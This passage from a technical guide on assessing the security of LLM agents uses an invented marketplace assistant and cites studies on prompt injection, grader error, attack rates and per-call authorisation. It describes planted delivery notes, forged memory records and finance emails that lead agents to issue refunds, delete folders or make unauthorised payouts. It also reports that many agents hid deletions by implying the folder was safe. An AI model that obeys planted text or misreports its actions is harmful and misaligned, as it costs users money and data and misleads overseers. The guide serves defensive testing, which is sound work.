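|---|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the project folder | 1.21% | 0.5% to 2.1% | 4 of 29 |
| A delete call on the project folder or a folder containing it | 12.9% | 6.6% to 20.1% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 11.4% to 29.9% | 16 of 29 |

The agents did the same things in all three rows. They named the project folder in 164 trials, deleted a folder containing it in another 1,659, deleted something else in 1,028, and deleted nothing in 11,443.

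The 12.9% is probably closest to the harm that matters, since the stored record was meant to preserve the project folder. But Leong chose this rule after seeing the results, and the deletions were simulated, so nobody observed whether the folder would have disappeared. The figure also includes calls that gave no folder name, which Leong read as referring to the whole workspace. Counting only calls with a full path lowers it to 11.2%. A dated rule protects against wishful scoring, but it can still be wrong. If it is, the assessor should report the result under both rules and run a new test with the better one. A test on real folders would have avoided the question, because the tester could check whether the project folder was still there.

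The agents' own accounts would not have been enough to establish what happened. Two LLM graders read the text from 1,647 of the trials in which an agent had deleted a parent folder. In 62.1% of these trials, both graders found that the agent reported a deletion and said or implied that the project folder was safe.

The rate also depended on the attack's wording and the system's policy. In a separate experiment, Leong gave o4-mini either the original forged record or new ones, with a system prompt that allowed or forbade deletion. The model followed the original record in 96% of trials when the prompt allowed deletion and in 40.5% when the prompt forbade it. It never followed the new records, so a test with only those would have made the prohibition look unnecessary.

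Success rates also depended on how the test conversation was set up. In one setup, the conversation ended with the forged record, delivered as a tool result. In the other, it ended with a user message. Moving from the first to the second raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 19.2% to 54.8% but lowered it against GPT-4.1-mini from 28.8% to 5.2%. The setups differed in other ways too, so the change in the final message may not be the cause. These results are a reason for the marketplace to test with the message format that its live assistant uses.

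Leong's intervals account for differences between the models, which makes the interval for the 1.21% figure 4.5 times as wide as it would be if all 14,294 trials were independent. That interval still covers only uncertainty about the models, not the choice of scoring rule. Leong also tested the models that were accessible, not a representative sample. The paper's October 2026 revision corrects a first version that reported only the 1.21% figure. It includes no data or code, so other researchers cannot rescore the trials.

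### Mistakes by automated graders

A program can read a tool call or a ledger with little room for error. Text, such as a reply that might mislead a customer, is harder to grade. Testers often use a second LLM, or a program that searches for telltale phrases, to judge thousands of replies.

Phrase searches can badly misclassify responses. Leong first used one to detect whether a model recognised the forged record, and it reported recognition in 98.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses. When Leong repeated the experiment, the search matched all 150 responses, but two LLM graders agreed that none of them called the record forged. The model had mostly written that it saw no sign of forgery, and the search matched the word despite the negation. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

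Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. If the true success rate is a, the grader recognises a share T of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share F of failures, the measured rate will on average be

T × a + F × (1 − a).

*Agentic Security* estimates that common phrase searches flag about 90% of real successes (T = 0.9) and wrongly flag about 30% of failures (F = 0.3). With a true success rate of 1%, the measured success rate would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or 30.6%. Only about 3% of the reported successes would be real, because failures are so much more common than successes.

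In principle, the assessor can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, but this works poorly for attacks that rarely succeed. If F were 0.29 instead of 0.30, the same measured rate of 30.6% would imply a true rate of 2.6% instead of 1%. For such attacks, someone has to check the reported successes by hand.

LLM graders tend to make the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A model trained for this task found 97% of the harmful responses, while three small general-purpose LLMs found 65%, 17% and 6%. The small models are weak by late 2026 standards, but their results show that a low attack success rate may only mean that the grader missed successful attacks.

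Grading is easier when the grader has evidence of what the system did. In *SynChain* (2026), an LLM grader read logs, the files an agent had produced and the agent's final response. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 cases, and all four errors were false alarms.

Variability in the grader adds more noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had LLMs grade the same jailbreak responses ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". For one attack, the success rate was 86% with the grader at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. The test set was small, so a few changed verdicts could move the rate a lot. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts removes chance false positives, but also excludes real successes that the grader missed even once. For a security assessment, it is safer to run the grader at temperature zero and have a person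 review the doubtful cases.

Grader errors can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. It reports a success rate of 60% for one system, where most of its errors are false alarms, and 46% for the other, where most are missed successes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that looked best in one comparison came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that uncertainty about the grader depended mainly on the type of attack. On attacks that hide control codes in text, for example, a fixed program was right 89.3% of the time and GPT-4o 64.3%. The assessor should therefore have people label a sample from each type of attack, not just one sample drawn from all attacks together.

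### Rates that change between tests

Suppose the marketplace finds two improper refunds in 200 attempts in June and six in 200 in September. The rate seems to have tripled, but even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. If the difference is real, the cause could be a change in the model, the server, the attacks or the grader.

Leong's results include all of these complications. The rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 100% in July to zero on August 19, but Leong had also changed the test program and the wording. The rate for GPT-5.2 rose from zero in July to 24.2% on August 14, then fell to 9.3% two days later. In contrast, three sessions with GPT-4.1-mini on a single day gave nearly identical rates among valid trials. Repeating a test on the same day can therefore make the results look more stable than they are.

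A model offered under one name can also behave differently depending on which server setup runs it. OpenAI's service returns a "fingerprint", a code for the setup that answered a request. With the same kinds of prompt, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials under one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 under another. The assessor should log this code where the provider supplies it, even if the provider has announced no changes.

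Sometimes a model's results change because the test changed. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The September system card gives 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require tests with its safety classifiers on. Those classifiers can pass a request to an older model, which happened in 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1. The older model was about as resistant on this benchmark, but a tester who didn't know about the switch would have attributed its results to Fable 5.1.

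The best protection is to keep an unchanged set of attacks and run it alongside the new ones. If the marketplace can still reach the old model version, the tester should alternate between the old and new versions on the same day, using the same attacks and grader. A difference is then much more likely to come from the model. If the old version is gone, the tester can at least regrade the stored records from the earlier test to rule out a change in the grader.

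### Parts that testers can still check exactly

Most of an LLM system is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide it into three layers: a shell of interfaces, tools and input processing; an orchestration layer that assembles prompts and manages the conversation; and the model. Standard software tests work well on the shell. In the orchestration layer, they can check the logic but not whether the resulting prompt will have the intended effect.

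For the marketplace, exact tests can establish whether:

- the payment service rejects €500.01, a negative amount, or two simultaneous refunds that together exceed the order's price;
- the order service refuses another customer's order;
- every ticket passes through the input filter before it reaches the model;
- the model receives only the tools on the approved list.

Testers do not need hundreds of attempts or a confidence bound for these checks, although a race condition may take many tries to appear. They need to choose the right inputs. Leong tested a program that stands between an agent and its files and checks every memory record and deletion. In 1,350 trials, it rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and it removed no file outside the permitted folder. The agents tried to delete something outside that folder 83 times. In 34 of these attempts, the path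 looked permitted but contained a link that led elsewhere. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have let these attempts through every time.

Leong describes this as a test of whether the program is correct, not an estimate of how it would withstand an attacker who adapts. The program also cannot check whether a permitted action is a good idea. When a component with valid permission relayed an attacker's instruction, the agent deleted files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The €500 limit likewise lets through a fraudulent refund of €300.

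## Matching the records and finding the cause of a mismatch

Once the three records are complete, the assessor puts them in a table with one row per threat. Each row covers one attacker, one entry point and one effect, such as a seller obtaining a refund through a delivery note. Three yes-or-no columns show whether anyone has stated a control against the threat, whether the threat model predicts the attack will succeed, and whether the testers observed the effect.

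Software engineers make a similar comparison between a program's design and its code. Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues (2021), in *Checking security compliance between models and code*, matched security designs with Java programs and sorted the results into three groups. In a convergence, the code does what the design requires. In an absence, the code lacks a planned protection. In a divergence, the code moves data in a way the design does not show. *In Specs we Trust?* (2025) treats divergences as the most important for security, because an undocumented data flow could leak information.

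A mismatch may also mean only that a document is out of date. Tuma and colleagues cite a study in which just 26% of open-source projects had ever updated their design diagrams. An attack test shows whether the difference does harm.

### The eight combinations

| Control stated | Success predicted | Effect observed | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The control works | Whether the attack reached the control |
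| Yes | No | Yes | The control is off, in the wrong place or cancelled by another component, or the provider does not do what people believed | The log at each stage, with the control on and off |
| Yes | Yes | No | The control is better than the analysts thought, or the attack was weak | Stronger attacks |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The control is too weak, as the analysts expected | Whether ordinary code could enforce the rule |
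| No | No | No | The system cannot produce the effect, or everyone overlooked something | Why the analysts expected the attack to fail |
| No | No | Yes | The design and the threat model both missed the attack | Similar attacks nearby |
| No | Yes | No | An undocumented control stopped the attack, or the attack was weak | What stopped each attempt |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody built a control against a known threat | Whether somebody accepted the risk |

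A "no" in the prediction column can mean that the analysts expected the attack to fail or that they never thought of it. The assessor should note which.

A row with three "no" answers can be harmless. The marketplace's assistant has no tool for closing accounts, so it needs no control against an attacker who tries to close one. The row is still worth keeping because the missing control becomes urgent if somebody later adds such a tool.

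When an attack fails against a system that appears unprotected, a control missing from the record may have stopped it. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which several models pass text to one another. A GPT-5 system without the researchers' own defence resisted all 90 attacks planted in tool results and stored memory. The logs showed that a filter run by the cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, had stopped 54 of them and the model had resisted the other 36. Llama 3.1 8B also resisted all 90, but had no such filter, so only the GPT-5 system would have lost protection by moving to another cloud provider. An assessor who finds a filter like this should add it to the control record and list the provider as its owner.

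If nothing in the logs explains the failure, the attack may have been too weak. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows one way to check. It starts with standard planted instructions, tries subtler deception on the cases where they fail, and then has an LLM that adapts to the defence rewrite the remaining attacks over ten rounds. If a predicted attack fails at all three stages, that is better evidence against the prediction than failure at the first stage alone.

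Even a good search misses real flaws. Lv and colleagues ran their auditing program on a version of the agent OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities. The program found 15 and raised no false alarms, so its positive findings were more reliable than its negative ones.

The observation column can also be wrong because of how the testers detect effects. In *AgentSpy* (2026), a program that watches what an agent does on a computer detected only 14 of 18 planted behaviours that the agent had carried out. *INFUSE* (2026) reports the opposite mistake. An LLM grader judged that an attack had taken over an agent because the agent's commands echoed the planted instruction, but a check of the files found no altered credentials and no stolen data.

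### Rows without a yes or no

Testers rarely have time for every row, and some tests break, so the table will usually have empty cells. Nobody should change these to "no" when tidying it. The NIST guide *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the finding "other than satisfied" both for possible problems and for cases in which the assessor could not get enough information. Separate findings are more useful because they show which rows have a known problem to repair and which still need a test.

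*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) uses three verdicts: violation, no violation observed, and inconclusive. A test counts as "no violation observed" only if an authorised action at the same boundary, such as a legitimate refund, succeeds in the same run. Garware deliberately broke the test program in several ways, for example by removing the function it was meant to call, and each broken test was inconclusive.

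Garware acknowledges a drawback of the rule, which is that the verdict is still inconclusive when the authorised action fails but the attack visibly succeeds. The marketplace should make an exception here, since a fraudulent refund in the payment ledger is a finding even if legitimate refunds were failing at the time.

### Finding the cause

The pattern of answers suggests where to look but does not prove a cause. If a control is stated, a failure is predicted and the attack succeeds, there are several possible causes, each needing a different fix: a filter never received the text, it misclassified the text, or another program undid the filter's effect.

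Reading the conversation afterwards is an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an assessor cannot tell from a finished transcript what caused a failure and what only happened alongside it, so the assessor has to change something and run the system again.

**Changing one component at a time.** Hossain and colleagues placed six text filters at different points in their system and removed them one by one. With all six on, instructions planted in the user's message succeeded 3% of the time against Qwen3 4B and 10% against Llama 3.1 8B. Without the filter on the user's message, the rates rose to 73% and 77%. Removing any other filter made almost no difference, so the filter on the user's message provided most of the protection against this attack.

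This technique can mislead when protections overlap. The filters stopped all 90 attacks on the Llama system through tool results and memory, but with the filters off, the model resisted all 90 itself. The attack success rate was zero both times, so someone who looked only at that rate might conclude that the filters did nothing. The assessor should therefore record what stopped each attempt and also test each control with the others off.

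The component to change can also be a single decision by the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the example of a support agent that an attacker tricks into issuing a refund. The program keeps the agent's earlier steps fixed, has the model make one decision again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to measure how often the refund still happens. Repeating an early decision also changes everything after it, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the example, this is the decision to give a refund, not the tool call that carries it out. Shah has checked the method's accuracy only on artificial cases with known causes.

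If the tester changes a permission and reruns the whole attack, the model may make a different request. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) avoids this by saving one request from the model and replaying it under several sets of permissions, resetting the files and records before each replay. Any difference in the result must then come from the permissions.

The experiment covered 128 invented scenarios and five small models. After reading planted instructions, the models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. Of these, 1,649 took effect under broad permissions, but none did when permissions were limited to the task. The other 405 failed even under broad permissions, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrower permissions. Hagverdiyev also recorded two harmful actions with no planted instruction in view, which is a reason to run harmless tasks alongside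 the attacks.

Replay covers only one decision. After a refusal, the model receives different text and may try something else, so the tester still needs to run complete attacks. If the model never makes the harmful request, the tester has no request to save and can write one by hand instead, as *MetaPermit* (2026) does to test an access control that an attack on the model might never reach.

A replay also has to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The assessor should therefore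 replay the original attack and confirm that the same thing happens before changing anything.

**Reading code and configuration.** Once experiments have shown which component matters, reading the code and configuration often explains why. For example, the software may call the filter before the order lookup, or a setting may turn the filter off for long messages. Reading is also the best way to find routes that nobody has attacked.

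### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented and describe an early version of the marketplace's assistant, before the order service had an ownership check. In this version, the marketplace relies on the provider's filter to catch planted instructions, and it removes links from the assistant's replies before emailing them to customers.

| Threat | Stated control | Success predicted | Observed | 95% interval |
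|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a refund above €500 | Limit in the payment service | No | 0 of 200 | Up to 1.5% |
| A customer reads someone else's order | Rule in the system prompt | Yes | 14 of 200 (7%) | 4% to 11% |
| A delivery note triggers a refund for undamaged goods | Provider's filter | No | 46 of 200 (23%) | 18% to 29% |
| A link in a reply reaches the customer | Link removal | No | 31 of 50 (62%) | 48% to 74% |

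Wilson's method gives the intervals for the last three rows. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses it because it works better than the usual approximation for small samples. The refund row shows the one-sided bound for a test with no successes.

**The refund limit.** In the logs, the model requested more than €500 in 37 of the 200 attempts, and the payment service rejected all 37. The other 163 attempts did not test the limit. The tester also sends requests for €500 and €501 directly to a test copy of the payment service, which accepts the first and rejects the second. The code compares every refund with the limit before paying it. This row has no gap, although the limit does not prevent several smaller refunds on one order.

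**Order privacy.** The system prompt tells the model to discuss only the customer's own orders. The tester resends the 14 successful lookup requests from the logs straight to the lookup tool, which returns another customer's order each time. It also returns 20 more orders that the tester picks at random. The tool's code searches by order number and never checks who is asking.

Next, the tester removes the rule from the prompt and repeats the attacks, and 118 of 200 succeed. The rule helps, but the system relies on the model alone to enforce it. This is a design oversight, because there is no effective control when the model doesn't follow the rule.

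The marketplace's engineers believed that the provider's filter screened everything the model read. The filter's log contains no entry for any of the 200 delivery notes. When the tester puts the same 200 texts into tickets, the filter blocks 183. The provider's documentation confirms that the filter screens only user messages, so the gap comes from the engineers' assumption about the provider's filter.

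The test with tickets is also useful for planning the repair. If the provider extended the filter to tool results, about 17 of the 200 texts would probably still get through, and some of those might produce refunds.

**Link removal.** The tester runs 50 replies that contain links through the link remover, and no clickable link comes out. But the remover leaves the web addresses as plain text, and the marketplace's email program turns many of them back into links. In the assembled system, 31 of the 50 emails contain a working link. When the tester replays the same 50 replies with the email program's automatic linking turned off, none of the emails contain one, so the link remover is a nullified control.

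The 62% cannot be compared directly with the 23% for delivery notes, because the link test began with replies that already contained links. It did not measure how often a seller could make the model write one. Repeating the test would give the same 31 links, because the link remover and the email program are ordinary code.

The filter and the link remover have the same pattern in the table: a stated control, a predicted failure and an observed success. Only the extra tests showed that the filter never received the text, and that the link remover worked but a later program undid its changes.

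### Severity

Ranking the gaps by importance requires more than the success rates. Natanzi and Tang note that the risk of a system in use also depends on what the attacker can do, which privileges the tools have, how well the operator monitors the system and how users behave.

In the example, order privacy has the lowest success rate of the three gaps but should probably come first. Anyone with an account can try it, and the marketplace cannot take back an address once a stranger has read it. If attempts were independent, a customer who sent ten tickets would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A more skilled attacker might succeed in far more than 7% of attempts, because the lookup tool doesn't limit which orders the model can retrieve.

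The delivery-note attack succeeds more often and costs the marketplace money immediately. At the observed success rate, 100 attempts to get a €500 refund would cost it about €11,500. But the attacker needs a seller's account and an accomplice, and the marketplace can suspend both and withhold the seller's earnings. Until the repair is ready, the marketplace could also have an employee approve every refund on an order with a long delivery note.

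The link attack needs a customer to click, so it would rank higher if the marketplace's customers were used to receiving payment links by email.

### Repair and retest

The easiest fix for order privacy would be a firmer sentence in the system prompt. It might reduce the successful attacks from 14 to three or four, but Leong found that such defences worked on some models and not others, and that reworded attacks could defeat them. The marketplace would have to retest the sentence with every new model.

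Instead, the marketplace adds a per-customer check to the lookup tool. The tool has to take the customer's account number from the login session. If it took the number from the model's request, an attacker could prompt the model to supply the victim's number.

The other two gaps need different repairs. For delivery notes, the marketplace could screen the lookup tool's output and withhold refunds until a warehouse has logged the return or an employee has approved the case. For links, the link remover should delete the whole address unless it is on an approved list. Turning off automatic linking in the marketplace's own program would not be enough, because many customers' email apps also turn addresses into links.

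The tester then repeats the 200 attacks on order privacy, and none succeed. Comparing this result with the earlier one is fair only if the model, the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of success stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken changing any of these to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The tester also confirms that customers can still read their own orders, because a lookup tool that rejects everyone would also pass the attack test.

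Fourteen attacks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If the repair had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so the chance of all 14 going from success to failure would be 1 in 2^14, or about 1 in 16,000. McNemar's exact test uses this reasoning and suits comparisons of two versions of a system that face the same attacks. The result shows that something improved, but not that the new check was responsible.

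The logs show that the model called the lookup tool for another customer's order in 16 of the 200 new attempts, and the tool rejected all 16. The tester also replayed the 14 requests that had originally succeeded, and the tool rejected those too.

By itself, the result of 0 in 200 allows a true success rate of up to 1.5% for similar attacks. But if the code shows that every search includes the account number from the login session, the wording of a ticket cannot change whose orders this tool returns.

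Reading the code can also show that the repair is too narrow. Garware gives an example from PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. Its developers added a check to stop untrusted tools from running, and in version 4.6.31 the reported attack no longer worked. But a second function also loaded tools without the check, so an attack through that function still worked until version 4.6.32. A tester who only repeated the reported attack on version 4.6.31 would have missed this.

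Suppose the assessor finds something similar in the marketplace's code. The refund tool accepts any order number and includes the delivery address in its confirmation. None of the 200 attacks used this tool. The marketplace then moves the per-customer check into the order service, which both tools have to call, and the tester expands the set to include attacks that use the refund tool.

The assessor has to read the code that the system runs. For PraisonAI, the public record listed version 4.5.139 as the first with the repair, but Garware found the check only in version 4.5.140 and later. Code can also be hard to interpret. In another framework, LlamaIndex, a function named in a security notice was identical before and after the supposed repair. Garware left that case open because the developers might have fixed the problem elsewhere.

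### When to compare the records again

The results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping versions of security evaluations because a new model or prompt can change the system's behaviour even if the application's code stays the same. A change does not always require a full reassessment, and the data-flow diagram shows which rows it could affect.

| Change | What to repeat |
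|---|---|
| New model, new provider or edited system prompt | Every attack whose outcome depends on the model or on a provider's filter |
| New tool or wider permissions | The diagram, predictions for the new effects, and direct requests to the tool |
| New source of text, such as customers' photographs | The diagram and attacks through the new source |
| Change to a filter, an email program or another component around the model | Replays of stored requests and replies that pass through it |
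| Change to the provider's contract or documentation | The control-record entries that depend on the provider |
| New type of attack, or a real incident | Rows with a similar entry point or effect |

Replays cost little because they don't call the model, so the marketplace can run them automatically before every software release. If it had run one for link removal, the replay would have failed as soon as somebody turned on automatic linking.

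### Errors in the comparison and how a reviewer can find them

The table can be wrong if an analyst changes a prediction after seeing the results. For example, an analyst who sees the 46 fraudulent refunds might change the prediction for the attack from "will fail" to "will succeed". The filter would then look like a known weakness, and the marketplace would never learn that its engineers had misunderstood what the provider does.

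Testers can also change the experiment until it gives the answer they expected. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the version. Vaccaro recommends registering plans in advance and disclosing earlier trials. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) puts its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring programs under version control before collecting data, so any later change is visible.

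A reviewer can compare the history of the predictions with the time of the first attack, then rescore a few logged attempts under the original wording. The reviewer can also compare the number of attempts in the results with the number of requests on the provider's bill. A large difference may mean that somebody left out some runs.

An error is harder to notice when all three records reflect one person's belief. An engineer who thinks the provider's filter screens everything might tell the assessor so, predict that planted instructions will fail, and then test the filter only with tickets. The table would show a stated control, a prediction that the attack will fail and no observed effect, which would agree because they all came from the same mistake.

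*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) studied two teams and found that both relied on assumptions to identify serious threats and to decide which threats to drop. The reviewer should trace each answer to its source and count answers from the same person or document as one piece of evidence. For a few rows where everything agrees, someone who has not seen the table should follow a piece of text through the running system and note which controls it reaches. In the example, this person would find no filter entry for the delivery note.

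Finally, an assessor may put a finding with several causes into one category. Such findings are probably common, since the attack paths that Lv and colleagues found contained about two weaknesses on average. Suppose a seller's delivery note makes the assistant write a fraudulent web address, and the email program turns it into a link. The attack depends on both a provider assumption and a nullified control. If the report mentions only the link, the marketplace may fix the email program but leave delivery notes able to trigger refunds.

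Changing one component at a time can encourage this mistake. Blocking the note stops the attack, and so does removing the address, so either one can look like the whole cause. Shah shows that when a failure needs two causes, their separately measured effects can add up to almost twice the total effect. In an artificial test, averaging over different combinations of steps gave two equally important causes nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

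The marketplace can decide what to repair without knowing the exact shares. The reviewer can ask for four runs of the attack: with no repair, with each repair alone, and with both. If each repair stops the attack on its own, the finding belongs in both categories. If the attack stops only when both repairs are in place, the attacker has two separate routes, and testing just one repair could have led the assessor to dismiss a real cause.

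## Design oversights

A design can lack a control against an attack because its builders overlooked the route the attack takes, trusted text from an internal tool, or confused permission to use a tool with permission to make a particular call.

### A route missing from the diagram

Suppose the marketplace's assistant also searches a collection of help articles, and the data-flow diagram shows support staff writing them. An engineer later adds a nightly job that copies popular product reviews into the collection. Anyone who can post a review can now add text that the model may read, but the diagram still shows only staff writing to the collection.

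As with the photographs that customers attach to tickets, the gap appears in the records only if an unguided tester or a real attacker finds the route. The new row then has an observed effect but no stated control and no predicted success.

The assessor can also find such a route without an attack, by taking the full text the model received for a few ordinary tickets and tracing each passage to whoever wrote it. If a passage has no matching arrow on the diagram, the diagram is missing a route. This requires better logs than many systems keep. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a simple log can show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

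A complete diagram is not always enough because, as Nagaraja and Bahsi observe, many early threat models list individual threats without connecting them into a path from an entry point to an attacker's goal. For example, "a customer can post a misleading review" sounds minor on its own, but it is more serious if the model reading the review can also issue refunds.

### Text from an internal tool

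*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, includes a system prompt for a fictional company's office assistant. The prompt tells the model to trust internal databases more than outsiders' documents because "system data is not editable by outside parties". That would be false at the marketplace, where sellers write the delivery notes in the internal order database and buyers write the gift messages.

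It is safer to decide field by field what to trust. *ROPE* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, trusts a user's order history only if the platform generated each value in it or checked its source. Under this rule, the assistant could rely on an order's date and price but not on its delivery note.

This kind of oversight rarely appears in the control record, because people don't list controls they think are unnecessary. The threat model predicts that an attack through the order database will fail, but the attack succeeds. In interviews, the assessor should ask who can write to each field, not whether the tool is internal.

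A gap's category depends on why the engineers left the field unchecked. The delivery-note gap in the worked example was a provider assumption because the engineers believed the provider's filter screened the notes. If they had skipped screening because the notes came from the company's own database, the same attack would have exposed a design oversight.

### The confused deputy

These mistakes are dangerous because the assistant can do things that the people writing to it cannot. A program is called a confused deputy when an attacker induces it to misuse its legitimate authority. The Comet browser's assistant became one when it sent a user's email to the auditors' server.

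Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

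Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the permission. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. The marketplace faces the same problem when it gives a refund tool to an assistant that could previously only look up orders. The lookup code stays the same, but a delivery note that could once cause only a wrong answer can now cost the marketplace money.

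Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

An LLM system can become a confused deputy without any planted text. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so it answers. The marketplace's early order-lookup tool had the same flaw. The fix is to check the permissions of the person asking instead of the agent's.

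That remedy may fail when the request comes from planted text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent for finance but omits the task's read-only restriction. The payment tool receives valid credentials and makes the payment. A user who handles invoices may well have permission to pay them, so checking the user's permissions would not stop the payment. The payment service would need data showing that the request came from the email.

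In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from an LLM, which he calls "inherently confusable". He recommends safeguards outside the model and repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the marketplace, the assistant would lose the power to issue refunds once it had read a seller's note. Since the order lookup returns the note with the order, the rule would also block most legitimate refunds unless the software left the note out of refund cases.

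### Permission to use a tool and permission to make a call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with particular values, may go ahead. Gating could give the marketplace's assistant a refund tool and no tool for closing accounts, but it could not allow a €40 refund on the customer's own order while blocking a €400 refund on a stranger's. Checking the format of the values doesn't help either, because a stranger's order number has the right format.

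Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of them used ordinary code to check the values in each call against a policy before the tool ran and block calls that failed the check.

| Toolkit | What limits the available tools | What the default code does with the values |
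|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The developer's list of tools | Usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The developer's list of tools | Checks that the tool exists, then passes the values to it |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of allowed actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | Forwards amounts, customers and payment references to Stripe |

Mellafe Zuvic used LangChain to build a demonstration agent for an invented merchant, with a tool that could change the account that receives the merchant's payouts. A script, used in place of a live model, requested that payouts go to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code ran the tool, and the mock payment system recorded the attacker's account. When the same request passed through ScopeGate, a control Mellafe Zuvic had written, the tool did not run. A second demonstration showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

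The script makes the result repeatable but doesn't show whether a real model would make the request. In separate trials, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the unauthorised payout ten times out of ten after reading text that resembled a routine finance update. In a wider test of unauthorised calls, the average attempt rate was 60.3% for 12 low-cost models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no attempts.

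ScopeGate puts each call through five steps:

1. The policy has to list the tool.
2. Each restricted value, such as a payout account, has to be on a list of approved values.
3. A payment has to be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. For tools that could pay twice by mistake, trusted software has to supply a key that identifies the request.
5. ScopeGate rejects the call if it fails any step or causes an error.

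The operator writes the policy, and no model output may go into it. Planted text can then change the account in a request but not the list of approved accounts.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways to bypass ScopeGate, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. These tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted "NaN" ("not a number") as an amount. Code that rejects amounts above a limit lets NaN through because checking whether NaN is above any limit returns "false".

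In a 40-round adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 received ScopeGate's reason for each denial and tried again. Of its 40 requests, 29 were unauthorised, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed the other two, which were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

Mellafe Zuvic designed both the control and its tests, and all the payments were simulated. But ScopeGate is ordinary code, so its published rules are better evidence of its protection than the 29 denials. The rules compare each payment with the ceiling separately, so they would not stop several smaller refunds on one order if each had its own key. The seller and accomplice's €300 refund would also pass, because the order is real and the amount is below the ceiling. *Agenra* (2026), which presents another program that checks agents' calls, acknowledges that such a program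 cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. To stop this fraud, the marketplace would have to add a rule, such as requiring a warehouse to log the return before the refund is paid.

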